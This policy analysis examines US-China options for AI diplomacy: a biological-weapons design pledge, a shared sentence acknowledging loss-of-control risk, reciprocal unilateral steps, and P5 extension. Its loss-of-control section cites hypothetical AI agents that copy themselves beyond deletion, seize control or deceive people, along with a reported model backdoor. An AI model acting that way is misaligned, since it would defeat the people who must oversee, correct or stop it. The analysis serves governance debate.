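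Specialized design tools are more relevant to expert teams. King and colleagues (2025), in *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, used AI to write complete genomes for viruses that infect only bacteria. They tested about 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. The model's developers had kept viruses of humans, animals and plants out of its training data. The experiment shows that AI can do some of the design work that experts used to do, but not that it can design a usable weapon. A state would also still have to produce, store and deliver whatever it designed.

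### Three possible texts

A joint statement could take at least three forms. The wording below is illustrative.

1. **Bare reaffirmation.** "The United States and China reaffirm their obligations under the Biological Weapons Convention, which already apply to weapons made with the help of AI."
2. **Design clause.** "Neither country will use AI to design or improve biological agents or toxins for hostile purposes against people, animals, crops or equipment."
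3. **Named practices.** "Before a government-funded laboratory uses AI to make a pathogen more dangerous, a senior official must approve the protective purpose in writing. Each country will describe such work in its annual report and answer the other's questions within 60 days."

The bare reaffirmation would add nothing to the law, but it would have political value as a reminder from two leaders that new technology does not weaken the existing ban. The word "already" matters because, without it, a special promise about AI might suggest that the Convention did not cover AI.

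The design clause would add a little more. A genome in a computer file is neither a germ nor a toxin, and lawyers could argue over whether writing one counts as "developing" a weapon. *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap*, from the US National Defense University's research institute INSS, describes this kind of weakness: governments can use the treaty to condemn malicious products and outcomes, but it does not cover the earlier activities that make them possible. The clause would settle the question for AI design without restricting vaccine research. Its list of targets follows *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026), which calls for measures under the Convention to cover threats to agriculture and military equipment as well as AI-enabled threats.

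The clause would still depend on purpose. A scientist designing a more dangerous virus to test a vaccine may use the same software and produce the same file as one designing it as a weapon.

The named practices would have the most effect because they would require officials to leave a record. An approval form would give domestic auditors something to check and a reluctant scientist grounds to refuse. The Convention already obliges members to consult one another about problems, but it sets no deadline for an answer. Vague reports would satisfy nobody, but an honest report on how a country uses AI in biodefense could reveal which attacks it fears and which it can't yet stop, so both militaries would resist it.

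### The case for and against

A short statement would require little of either government. Both are bound by the treaty, say they obey it, and have diplomats who work on it every year. Neither the reaffirmation alone nor the design clause would expose secrets or slow legitimate laboratories. A statement from the two leading AI powers could also give other countries a text to copy at the 2027 review conference.

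The obvious objection is that the reaffirmation would be redundant, because it would repeat a legal duty in a weaker form, whereas the human-control pledge addressed something no treaty covered. This objection applies less to the design clause, but only for the early stage of a program.

Verification is a more serious problem here than it was for the nuclear pledge, which leaders have their own reasons to keep. A government that wanted a secret biological weapon would have good reason to sign the statement and continue its program. The Soviet Union did this with the Convention, which it joined in 1975 while keeping an offensive program that President Boris Yeltsin confirmed in 1992. Since even a binding treaty failed to end that program, a sentence in a summit document would not stop a government with the same intentions.

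Supporters can answer that China and the United States have other reasons to abstain from biological weapons. A contagious weapon may spread back to the country that released it, and two nuclear powers do not need one to deter each other. The pledge might then help by reducing suspicion, since either country could be tempted to start a program if it feared the other was secretly using AI for one. But only the named practices would provide any information to ease that fear.

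The pledge could also make accusations worse. The State Department would probably assess China's compliance with the pledge in its annual report, and Beijing could do the same for American laboratories. The misreported sentence about AI suggests how such a dispute would start. A consultation clause requiring each side to raise its questions privately before publishing a finding would reduce the danger, though Congress expects the report every year and might not wait.

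A suspicious outbreak would test how useful a joint statement is. Suppose a new strain of influenza spreads through an American naval base in the Pacific, and commentators claim that its genome looks as if a Chinese AI model designed it. Under either of the short texts, Beijing could only repeat that it does not do such things. Investigators would need samples, sequences and access to laboratories. The UN secretary-general already has a mechanism for investigating alleged biological attacks, and China has nominated experts and laboratories to its roster. In a crisis, a promise by both governments to admit a UN team within days would therefore be more useful than any of the three texts, but it would also be much harder to obtain. Trump used his UN speech to blame the last pandemic on "reckless experiments overseas", and Beijing would expect the first request for access to be aimed at China.

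## A shared acknowledgment that advanced AI could escape human control

Under this proposal, Washington and Beijing would agree on one sentence stating that loss of control over frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, is a real risk to both countries. The sentence would not oblige either government to do anything. Rivals should find this danger easier to admit than the intentional harm addressed by a pledge on biological weapons, because the harm from losing control of an AI system might be an accident that nobody wanted.

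Former officials and scientists come closest to asking for such an acknowledgment. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026), published by the Institute for Security and Technology, recounts a trip to Shanghai and Beijing two weeks before Trump's May visit. Kelly had worked on cybersecurity at the National Security Council, and Beall had directed AI strategy at the Pentagon's AI center. The paper argues that making common cause with China on loss of control is a strategic choice and "not a concession". It calls for structured dialogue but does not propose an agreed text.

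The scientists of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, who include Andrew Yao and the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio, proposed in a written statement in Beijing in March 2024 that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. In a second statement, in Venice that September, they warned that losing human control of advanced AI could be catastrophic for all of humanity. Some leaders of AI companies have also begun to discuss the subject. Xiao notes that Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, called in July 2026 for urgent action on the risks of human-level AI, and that the head of the Chinese company DeepSeek and a co-founder of its rival Z.ai have spoken publicly about human-level AI and the need to evaluate its safety.

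### What each government has said

One of the earliest Chinese warnings came in 2023, when Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". The quotation appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI.

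Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's speech at Davos in January 2025 is weaker evidence. Ding warned of a "gray rhino", a large, obvious danger that everyone ignores, but in the passage MIRI quotes, the danger comes from reckless competition among countries. Ding did not mention machines escaping control. China's AI safety governance framework is much more specific. The first version, which a national standards committee published in September 2024, lists the possibility that AI will acquire resources on its own, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. The framework is guidance for developers and has no legal force.

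At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026, Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control" and to keep AI "always under human control". He repeated the second phrase at the White House in September and in Shenzhen in November. The joint results were vaguer. The Chinese Foreign Ministry listed eight outcomes from the September visit, and the seventh, on AI, mentions "risks and benefits" but not loss of control.

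In September, Trump called AI risks a hoax and said that he was himself a sufficient guardrail against rogue AI (ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). He wrote that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026). On September 24, hours before meeting Xi, he posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", that China agreed, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department (Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails*, 2026).

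Xi did not confirm this account of China's position. The same day, he said the two countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI development under human control. According to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026), this was the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

By November, Trump had softened. Phoenix reported that in an interview with CBS's *60 Minutes*, he called the dangers manageable, offered to work with Democrats on safeguards and did not object to guardrails, as long as they did not leave the United States a distant second to China. On November 19, he told the other leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "bad elements" that needed careful management. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reports that he also opposed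 "any form of robust regulation", while EconoTimes reports that he opposed global regulation. If he objects only to global rules, he could still agree to something with Beijing alone.

Later that day, Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought there should be "at least minimum guardrails", but that they had not gone into the definition. It is unclear whether he meant the definition of "superintelligence" or of "minimum", because BigGo Finance reports the remark both ways. A minimum guardrail could be a ban on models that copy themselves, or only a hotline. Xinhua's account of the meeting doesn't include the phrase, so the remark shows that Trump no longer rejects every safeguard, but not that he and Xi agreed on one.

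Other American officials take the danger more seriously. In September, Bessent named runaway agents as a risk on which the two countries should find common ground. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren cite a Wall Street Journal profile of him that described a standing effort within the administration to monitor risks "ranging from runaway systems to catastrophic misuse". *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) draws the same contrast between the president's posts and the talks. But after Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, AsiaOne reported. A lead may help against hackers, but it would not stop an American model from escaping its own laboratory.

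Both governments have already signed something close to the proposed sentence. In November 2023, at a summit in Britain, China and the Biden administration joined about thirty countries in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which mentions risks from "unintended issues of control". Beijing was the reluctant side in the negotiations over nuclear weapons a year later. On loss of control, Xi has now said most of what the sentence would need, and the White House is the reluctant side.

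### Three meanings of "controllable"

In Shanghai, Xi also asked countries to ensure that AI is "secure and controllable", according to Xiao. That phrase does not necessarily refer to the risk of AI escaping human control. The Chinese term, *anquan kekong*, is much older than that worry. In 2014, China's banking regulator told banks to buy more "secure and controllable" technology, which meant technology controlled by the Chinese state and Chinese users. The perceived danger was foreign suppliers. Those suppliers feared that they would have to hand over source code or lose the business to Chinese firms, and Beijing suspended the rules the next year after they protested.

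*Kekong* can also mean that a developer has control over its product: it can trace faults, correct them and withdraw the product from sale. In a third sense, it can mean control over the system itself, so that someone can still stop it. The table applies the three meanings to four hypothetical cases.

| Case | Does the Chinese state have control? | Does the developer? | Does anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|
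| A foreign supplier can switch off a model that a Chinese bank depends on | No | Yes | Yes |
| A company deliberately offers a chatbot that answers questions Beijing forbids | No | Yes | Yes |
| Criminals run a modified open-weight model on their own computers | No | No | Yes, the criminals |
| An AI agent copies itself across the internet faster than anyone can delete it | No | No | No |

Only the last case fits Kelly, Beall and Elmgren's definition of loss of control, in which systems become too autonomous and capable for people to "reliably oversee and correct". But a Chinese official could sincerely describe all four cases as AI that is not controllable. Xiao mentions a real dispute of this kind, in which China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude and Alibaba then banned the model from internal use. A backdoor would let an outsider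 control the model, which is a different problem from no one being able to control it.

Trump and Xi could agree to "keep AI safe and controllable" but mean different things by it. Beijing could carry out the agreement by licensing chatbots, checking their training data and keeping foreign models out of its banks. Washington would expect work on whether people can still stop an advanced model. If an agent from a Chinese company spread through American servers a year later, American officials could accuse Beijing of breaking its word. Beijing could reply that the company held a license and followed every rule, and each government would have kept the agreement as it understood it.

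The word "control" is ambiguous in English. When Trump said in Shenzhen that he opposed anything "to control and stifle SI", he meant regulation, which he had promised to prevent. On the same day, Xi asked him to keep AI under human control. Xi's own wording also varies, at least in translation. In September, he wanted "the development of AI" under human control, which could mean that governments should steer the industry. In July and November, he spoke of controlling AI itself.

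Using the White House's term, "super intelligence", in the statement would add another difficulty. Trump uses it for AI in general, but researchers use it for a future system far more capable than people. Many American readers would therefore take "super intelligence could escape human control" to be about the distant future, while the Chinese text, which would say "AI", would cover models already in use.

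### A sentence with one meaning

Negotiators could avoid most of this by describing the event instead of naming it. An illustrative version would be:

> "The United States and China recognize that people could lose the ability to oversee, correct or stop an advanced AI system, even when its developer and both governments are trying to stop it. If this happened in either country, it could harm both."

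The verbs "oversee", "correct" and "stop" replace the adjective "controllable", and Chinese has an ordinary verb for each. Both sides have used similar language. "Oversee" and "correct" come from the American researchers' definition, and "stop" recalls Zhang's button. "People" means anyone, which excludes the case of the criminals in the table, because they control their model. The clause about the developer and the governments excludes the banned chatbot and the foreign supplier, because in both cases somebody could stop the system but chooses not to.

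A second sentence could rule out the meanings that each side fears: "This statement does not concern what AI systems may say, who may sell them, or how each country regulates them." This would assure Trump that he had not endorsed regulation, and Americans that they had not endorsed Chinese censorship. Beijing might regret losing a phrase it has used for years, but Xi's "always under human control" could stay in an introductory line, where its exact meaning would not matter.

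The draft does not specify how long a loss of control must last to count as one. A company may lose track of an agent for two days and then recover it, and milder incidents of this kind already happen. The rules of the incident channel are a better place to set a minimum duration, because they will need revising and a presidential statement should not.

### How much Chinese officials mean it

MIRI's collection is the most convenient evidence that Beijing would sign such an acknowledgment sincerely, but MIRI chose the twelve entries to show that China wants to coordinate. Seven quote Chinese officials or texts that China issued or signed, and only two of those quotations, from Xi and Zhang, mention AI getting beyond human control. The other five concern competition, nuclear weapons, or the wish for a global framework. MIRI's excerpt from Xi's Shanghai speech also omits "secure and controllable",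 the most ambiguous phrase in the speech.

The most alarming statements in the collection come from scientists. Yao expects sufficiently intelligent models to deceive people. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the Security Council that AI might cause human extinction, and said on a panel with Senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026 that nobody has a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough. Xue Lan, who was on the same panel and advises China's cabinet, said that existing agreements on AI were less effective than they should be because they were too fragmented. All three have access to officials, and Beijing probably would not let them speak if their views were unwelcome, but this does not show that officials agree with them.

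A skeptic can add that almost all the official statements come from international events, such as Davos, the UN and the Shanghai conference, where China is competing for influence and can sound responsible without committing to anything. In the same Shanghai speech, Xi asked for a "consensus-based global governance framework", and China used the conference to launch a new AI organization based in the city. The conference chair's statement, as Xiao describes it, stressed abuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and criminal networks. Chinese developers also publish few safety results, which gives further grounds for doubt.

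Other evidence is harder to dismiss as diplomacy. The safety framework is written for Chinese developers, not the audience at Davos, and China's national emergency plan covers AI incidents. Xi's repetition of one formula at three meetings in 2026 is also some evidence. Chinese officials pay close attention to such fixed phrases, known as *tifa*, because ministries infer from a leader's wording what they may safely work on.

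The evidence is strong that Chinese leaders recognize loss of control as a distinct danger and want to be on record about it. The evidence that they fear it more than falling behind is much weaker, and almost nothing suggests that they would hold back a leading Chinese company because of it. A shared acknowledgment requires only that they recognize the danger and are willing to say so. The Chinese record is therefore enough to support an acknowledgment, but not the limits that some of its supporters hope would follow.

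### What the sentence would make possible

The acknowledgment would serve first as an instruction to staff. The AI dialogue's mandate names no particular risk, and Xiao complains that Beijing has not publicly set out an agenda for it, which leaves Washington to propose most of the topics. If both presidents had named loss of control, a technical official on either side could put it on the agenda without first arguing that it belonged there. The acknowledgment would also give a written purpose to the joint working group Xiao proposes on malfunctions of frontier systems, which would meet regularly to compare evaluation methods, expectations for testing before release, and ways of classifying risks.

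The acknowledgment could also protect scientists. Xiao writes that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet, and that they need to be able to do so without worrying that it will make later travel or exchanges harder. If an employer asked a researcher why she had discussed runaway models with foreigners, she could cite her own president's acknowledgment of the risk.

The acknowledgment might also make accidents easier to report. A US official would find it less humiliating to tell China that an American AI agent had escaped if both governments had already said that such failures can happen to anyone. The effect on the recipient may be greater. A duty officer in Beijing who might otherwise suspect a cover story would have somewhat more reason to take the message seriously if Xi had already endorsed a statement that such an escape was possible.

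None of this would help a company's lawyers, who worry about liability at home and would worry just as much after a summit.

The last and most distant use of the acknowledgment is as a basis for shared limits. It makes little sense to negotiate the scientists' rule against unapproved self-copying while one president calls the danger a hoax. Nuclear diplomacy offers a hopeful precedent. In Geneva in November 1985, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and two years later they signed a treaty that eliminated a class of missiles. Their statement gave negotiators an aim that neither leader could disown, though the treaty had many other causes. Everybody had also seen what nuclear weapons do, whereas the worst cases of loss of control are still forecasts.

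### Reasons to doubt it

The Bletchley Declaration is the best evidence that an acknowledgment can have little practical effect. Six months after signing it, the two governments met in Geneva, and the Chinese delegation still wanted to discuss chips. If the declaration had no visible influence on even the first meeting's agenda, supporters of a new acknowledgment cannot promise much from it. They can reply that "issues of control" was a few words in a long multilateral text negotiated by ministers and officials, while a sentence from Xi and Trump would carry more weight with the agencies below them. That is probably true in China, but US agencies would look to see whether the president repeated it.

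Many in Washington would object for a different reason, fearing that Beijing could use the admission to slow the United States, which leads in AI. Trump's worry about coming second and Bessent's faith in the American lead both suggest this objection. If the United States conceded that frontier models might escape control, China could cite the concession in every forum and call for limits on the largest training runs. Those limits would first affect the American companies that can afford such runs.

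The risk is real but small, because the draft contains no limit and Washington could refuse any that Beijing proposed later. Beijing can also already quote Silicon Valley executives, who have issued the same warnings in public. Chinese officials have a similar suspicion, that Washington could use an agreed statement that models can escape to justify keeping Chinese models out. Xiao reports that Washington has considered extra security reviews of Chinese models and open-weight systems.

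The more serious doubt is whether Washington would stand by the sentence. It would reveal no secrets and require no inspectors or new agency, so its value depends entirely on both governments continuing to mean it. Trump moved from "hoax" to "minimum guardrails" in about nine weeks, and he could reverse himself even faster. According to the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, the two sides will draw up an action plan for the relationship, and Bessent and He Lifeng could include the sentence with little political downside. But if Trump mocked the idea online a month later, the Chinese officials who had argued for candor about accidents would be worse off than if nobody had signed anything.

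## Parallel declarations and reciprocal unilateral steps

A shared sentence on loss of control would help only as long as both presidents stood by it. Washington and Beijing could also start with unilateral steps. One government would announce a restraint, carry it out and watch how the other responded. If the other did something comparable, the first would go further. If not, it would stop or reverse the step. This approach requires no common text, legislative ratification or initial trust between the two sides.

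The American psychologist Charles Osgood developed this method in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962) and called it graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, or GRIT. He saw each superpower answering threats with threats while it waited for the other to concede, and he wanted "an arms race in reverse". *Clinton St. Quarterly* (1987) quotes his rules. A government should announce each step in advance as part of a deliberate policy and invite the rival to respond in some form. It should spread its steps over several fields, take bigger risks only as the rival responds, and continue for a considerable time even if the rival does not respond at first. It must also be sincere, because Osgood expected both allies and enemies to notice insincerity.

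The size of a step is hard to get right. According to the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013), Osgood wanted each step to be small and reversible enough not to endanger the country taking it, but large enough to convince an adversary that something had changed.

### What a first step can lose

Suppose a government loses 1 unit by taking a step, whatever its rival does, and gains 5 units if the rival matches it. If the chance of a match is *p*, the average result is 5*p* − 1, which is positive when *p* is greater than one in five. If *p* is three in ten, the step is worth taking even though the rival will probably not match it.

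Suppose the government has ten such steps in mind, and assume for simplicity that the rival will match either all of them or none. If the government takes all ten at once, it gains 50 − 10 = 40 if the rival matches them and loses 10 if it doesn't, so it still needs a one in five chance of a match to break even. If it takes them one at a time, it still gains 40 if the rival matches them all, but it can stop after the first unmatched step and lose only 1. This plan is worth trying when 40*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means any chance of a match above one in 41.

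This advantage disappears if the government cannot see whether the rival has matched its steps. It would not know when to stop, so it might take all ten steps and lose 10. But with even a 50% chance of noticing each failure to match, it would lose only about 2 on average before stopping.

| How the government proceeds | Average loss if the rival never matches | Chance of matching needed |
|---|---|---|
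| All ten steps at once | 10 | 1 in 5 |
| One at a time, every failure visible | 1 | 1 in 41 |
| One at a time, half of failures visible | 2 | 1 in 21 |
| One at a time, no failure visible | 10 | 1 in 5 |

Nobody can measure these costs and gains for a real policy, and real rivals change their minds. A rival also has less reason to match a step if nobody can see it do so, which lowers *p*. Bidgood, a nuclear nonproliferation researcher, cites the scholar Nicholas Wheeler's further objection that a rival may match several small steps and still cheat when the stakes are higher, which GRIT does nothing to prevent. If the tenth step cost 10 instead of 1, a rival could match the first nine just to exploit the last. Osgood seems to have taken such worries seriously, because in 1980 he published a longer list of rules that put much more weight on protecting the side that moves first.

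### The Cold War record

The Soviet Union and the United States tried unilateral steps several times, with mixed results. Between 1953 and 1961, Nikita Khrushchev cut the Soviet armed forces by more than two million men. The Eisenhower administration dismissed the cuts as propaganda, saying economic trouble had forced him to make them, and did not respond. Khrushchev had also undermined the effect of the cuts by boasting about his missiles, according to *Arms Control without Treaties?* (Bunn and Holloway, 1998), a study of such steps written by a former arms control negotiator and a historian.

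President John F. Kennedy had more success in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as the Soviet Union did not. Five days later, according to Clinton St. Quarterly, Khrushchev ordered a halt to strategic bomber production. A treaty banning all but underground tests soon followed. The pace slowed by autumn. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, who studied the episode, blamed rising expectations, West German objections and the approaching American election. Osgood's influence on Kennedy is uncertain. The Belfer Center article describes Kennedy as familiar with the book, but his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later said that he himself had not heard of GRIT until long afterward.

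Kennedy's offer was conditional, and Bunn and Holloway find that most of the steps that worked were too. A leader can more easily defend a step at home if it depends on the rival doing the same. Bunn and Holloway also believe that secret talks between the two governments came before all the successful conditional steps of the 1960s. This weakens the idea that the method can replace diplomacy, and it suggests that officials could use the AI dialogue to find out privately which steps the other side would match.

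The main exception was Mikhail Gorbachev's announcement in December 1988 that he would cut 500,000 troops and demand nothing in return. Bunn and Holloway credit it with more important long-term results than any other step they studied. It also angered Soviet conservatives, who thought NATO had given too little back, and many of them supported the 1991 coup against him.

A closer precedent for what Washington and Beijing could do on AI dates from 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union made separate but identical declarations supporting a UN resolution against putting weapons of mass destruction into orbit. Four years later, they turned the commitment into a treaty.

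### The September texts side by side

The results of Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026 also exist only as two separate documents, a White House fact sheet and a Chinese list of eight outcomes. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) gives the main points of the fact sheet, and Xinhua published the Chinese list in full.

| Subject | White House | China |
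|---|---|---|
| Name of the AI talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Term for the technology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | No such agreement |
| Iran | Can never have a nuclear weapon | Should honor its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons |
| Tariffs | Agreed recommendations covering $30 billion of goods in each direction | An arrangement for a $30 billion reciprocal reduction |
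| Coal | China plans to import at least 10 million metric tons from the United States in 2027 and again in 2028 | Not mentioned |
| Rare earths | Work continues on American concerns about shortages | Not mentioned |
| Refined petroleum | Trump urged Xi to increase production | Not mentioned |

China's list includes the two countries' alliance in the Second World War, praise for joint drug investigations and the loan of two pandas to Zoo Atlanta. The Korea Times mentions none of these in its account of the American document, though a news summary may leave out small items. The White House also left out Taiwan, which China's foreign ministry included in a separate readout, according to Focus Taiwan's *White House fact sheet omits Taiwan in Xi-Trump talks* (2026).

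On AI, the different dates could matter, because a meeting in October would have met the American deadline but not the Chinese one. The translation could matter too. The Chinese original says the next "dialogue" will take place in November, using the same word as the name of the talks, while the English versions say "exchange". The two presidents' conversation in Shenzhen could count as an exchange, but it is harder to count as a session of the dialogue, so a Chinese official could reasonably maintain that a session is still due.

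Both documents promise a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", but the two governments may mean different things by fairness. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said it includes not seeking "unilateral absolute advantage", according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). American officials who want to keep a commanding lead in AI have surely not agreed to that. The White House fact sheet has "Fair and Reciprocal Relationship" in its title, and its contents suggest that the White House was thinking mainly of trade.

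Two separate statements are quicker to produce than a joint one. Negotiators did not have to agree on what to call AI, a dispute that could have delayed the incident channel for weeks. Trump could tell Americans that Xi had accepted his term without Xi having to use it. Each leader could also emphasize what his own public wanted to hear.

The drawback of separate texts appears later, when something goes wrong. If China imports only 4 million tons of American coal in 2027, Washington will complain of a broken promise and Beijing can point out that its own list contains no such promise. Outsiders cannot tell whether an item that appears in only one text was agreed and then played down by the other side, or never agreed. The sentences on AI are less exposed to this problem because they match closely. But they don't commit either government to act first, so they are not reciprocal unilateral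 measures, which Bunn and Holloway define as actions, "not just words". Either side could easily take such a measure by publishing the name of the office that will answer the incident channel.

### Two American declarations of 2022

The United States has recently tried the method on China twice, and the first attempt concerned nuclear weapons. In a paper for the 2022 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Britain had made a similar promise in a policy paper that June, and the United States repeated the promise in its Nuclear Posture Review in October. In May 2024, a State Department official publicly invited China and Russia to say the same.

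Xi made a matching pledge in Lima that November, more than two years after the original paper. The declaration gave negotiators wording to start from, but the pledge still took long negotiations. It was also narrower than the 2022 text. The Lima pledge covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the word "informing" in the 2022 text also covers warning systems and the staff who prepare a leader's options. Washington could therefore ask Beijing to match the rest of the existing US promise, which may be easier than drafting a new one.

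The second attempt concerned missile tests that destroy satellites. In November 2021, Russia destroyed one of its own satellites in such a test, leaving more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris in orbit. The following April, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer conduct such tests and invited other countries to join. More than 35 did, including Canada, Japan, Germany, Britain, South Korea and France. In December 2022, the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 to call on all states to make the same commitment.

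China and Russia voted against, India abstained, and China has not made the pledge. China and Russia objected that it restricted tests but not the weapons themselves, and that the United States had already shown in 2008 that its missile worked. They prefer their own proposed treaty on weapons in space. Only four countries have ever destroyed a satellite with a missile, and of these only the United States has promised not to do it again. Nearly all the countries that made the pledge after it therefore gave up nothing they could already do.

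China's conduct looks more restrained than its vote. It has not destroyed a satellite since 2007, when its test left thousands of fragments in orbit. Any country with good radar would notice another such test within hours, so the United States can tell whether China is refraining from them even though China has not promised to.

A legislature can reciprocate a rival's unilateral step even when the executive does not, as happened with anti-satellite weapons in the 1980s. In 1983, the Soviet leader Yuri Andropov promised not to be the first to put such weapons into space. Bunn and Holloway recount that the Reagan administration answered a later Soviet appeal with a test in 1985. Congress then cut off money for further tests against objects in space, on condition that the Soviet Union continued its own restraint, and kept the restriction in some form until 1995.

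### Steps either government could take on AI

Most of the available steps come from analysts who had agreements or domestic reforms in mind, but either government could take them alone.

| Step | Closest supporters | What outsiders could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Publish policy on AI in nuclear command | Kahl, who wants the two sides to exchange principles for military AI; Sun, who wants states to demonstrate human control | The text, but not whether officers follow it |
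| Declare some targets off limits, starting with nuclear command networks | Kahl | Only violations that the victim detects and can trace |
| Publish results of safety tests | Khanna, for CAISI's tests of Chinese models | Everything for open-weight models, because anyone can repeat the test; little for closed ones |
| Match company safety commitments | *emergency response measures for catastrophic ai risk*, for the Chinese half | Whether companies publish policies and results, but not what they do before release |

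The White House has already taken a small first step on military policy by publishing a summary of its June 2026 directive on AI in national security. China could match it by publishing a document of the same length. The United States could then add a paragraph on nuclear command, using its 2022 wording.

A declaration about targets is the least suited to this method. If China stopped probing American warning networks, the Americans might conclude only that its hackers had become harder to detect. This resembles the last row of the worked example, where the government cannot tell when to stop. Both sides may still want such a declaration for its own sake, but they should not treat it as a test of good faith.

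Test results suit the method much better. CAISI could publish a full safety test of an American open-weight model, including the failures, and invite a Chinese institute to do the same for a Chinese model. Each could then repeat the other's tests without meeting. But the best American models are closed, and the government's planned process for evaluating their cyber abilities is classified, so Washington would have to release at least a summary of the results before Beijing could reciprocate.

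Outsiders can check whether companies keep a commitment to publish safety results by counting what they publish. Leading Chinese developers have published such results for only a small share of their models. If the White House persuaded the main American developers to publish certain results with every new model, and Chinese regulators asked Chinese developers to do the same, analysts would know within months whether the Chinese share was rising.

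These steps also fit the White House's current attitude, because the United States chooses them for itself, can reverse them at any time, and gives no foreign body a say over American AI. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, quotes Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, who supports dialogue but insists that it must not "drift toward global governance".

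### Promises that are easy to drop or to polish

A government can withdraw a declaration as easily as it made it. Khrushchev halted Soviet nuclear tests in March 1958, and Eisenhower halted US tests in November. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961 after sharp disagreements over Berlin, citing French tests as its justification, and Kennedy soon resumed US testing. Bunn and Holloway count the lack of legal obligation among the method's main weaknesses, along with vagueness and the usual absence of verification.

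Countries can leave treaties too. The United States left the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, though it had to give six months' notice, which a declaration does not require. A government could add a notice period to its declaration by promising to announce any change of policy 90 days in advance. Lawmakers can also make a restraint harder to drop, as Congress did when it restricted funding for anti-satellite tests. Because each step is small, the side that kept its word loses little when the other backs out.

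A harder problem is that governments can word their own declarations to flatter themselves. They may renounce something they never wanted or have already finished, which is how Beijing sees the American moratorium on anti-satellite missile tests. Either government could declare that its military AI systems always remain under human control without changing anything. The best protection is to give credit only for declarations that include a deadline and a countable result, such as "ten test reports by June". Even a self-serving declaration has some use because critics at home and abroad can quote it later, but it does not justify a larger step in return.

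Skeptics may add that statements requiring no sacrifice or risk carry no information, because a hostile government would make them too. Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, finds that this holds in a standard model of bargaining over a single issue. With two or more issues, a state can sometimes use such statements to show which matters more to it. The model deals with threats and demands, not safety, so it offers only modest support for declarations on AI risk. Still, it suggests that if each government published a short ranked list of the AI dangers it most wanted the other to address, the order might be informative even if publishing the list required no sacrifice or risk.

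## Taking bilateral measures to the nuclear powers and wider forums

Other governments can adopt declarations that the United States and China have already made. The human-control pledge is the obvious first choice, because some version of it has been made by four of the five states that the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognizes as nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain, or the P5). The measures on civilian AI could also be extended to more countries, but no existing forum suits both Washington and Beijing.

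### The P5 process in 2026

The five have held their own nuclear talks, known as the P5 process, since a 2009 conference in London. The process has no treaty, secretariat or budget. The chair usually rotates once a year, and the country holding it arranges meetings of experts and senior officials. The group issues only statements and documents that all five approve, so the results are few and cautious. A working group led by China produced a glossary of nuclear terms in 2015, and on January 3, 2022, the five leaders declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Croucher (2026) points out in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that Russia invaded Ukraine 52 days later. Since then, the five have met mostly at expert level.

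The process was in poor condition in 2026. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February. At the NPT review conference that spring, the United States said it had proposed arms control talks among several powers. China's disarmament director replied that China had no interest in such talks and that Washington was trying to shift its own responsibilities onto others (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*). Yet the five worked together at the same conference to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. Evidently they can still cooperate on a text that, like the pledge, requires little of any of them.

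The November 2026 summit in Shenzhen opened another route when Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, though Croucher notes that it has no date, venue or agenda. Reuters reports that China has long resisted formal nuclear talks because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia. That objection does not apply to human control, which is unrelated to the number of warheads. The clauses Croucher quotes from the declaration do not mention AI, so the leaders probably missed a chance to raise it.

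Britain and France would be absent from a three-way dialogue. Their absence would have little effect on the pledge, which both have already made, but it would matter politically. According to Reuters, the Shenzhen trip raised new questions among American allies about Trump's closeness to Putin, and they would want to hear about any nuclear text beforehand.

### Russia's missing promise

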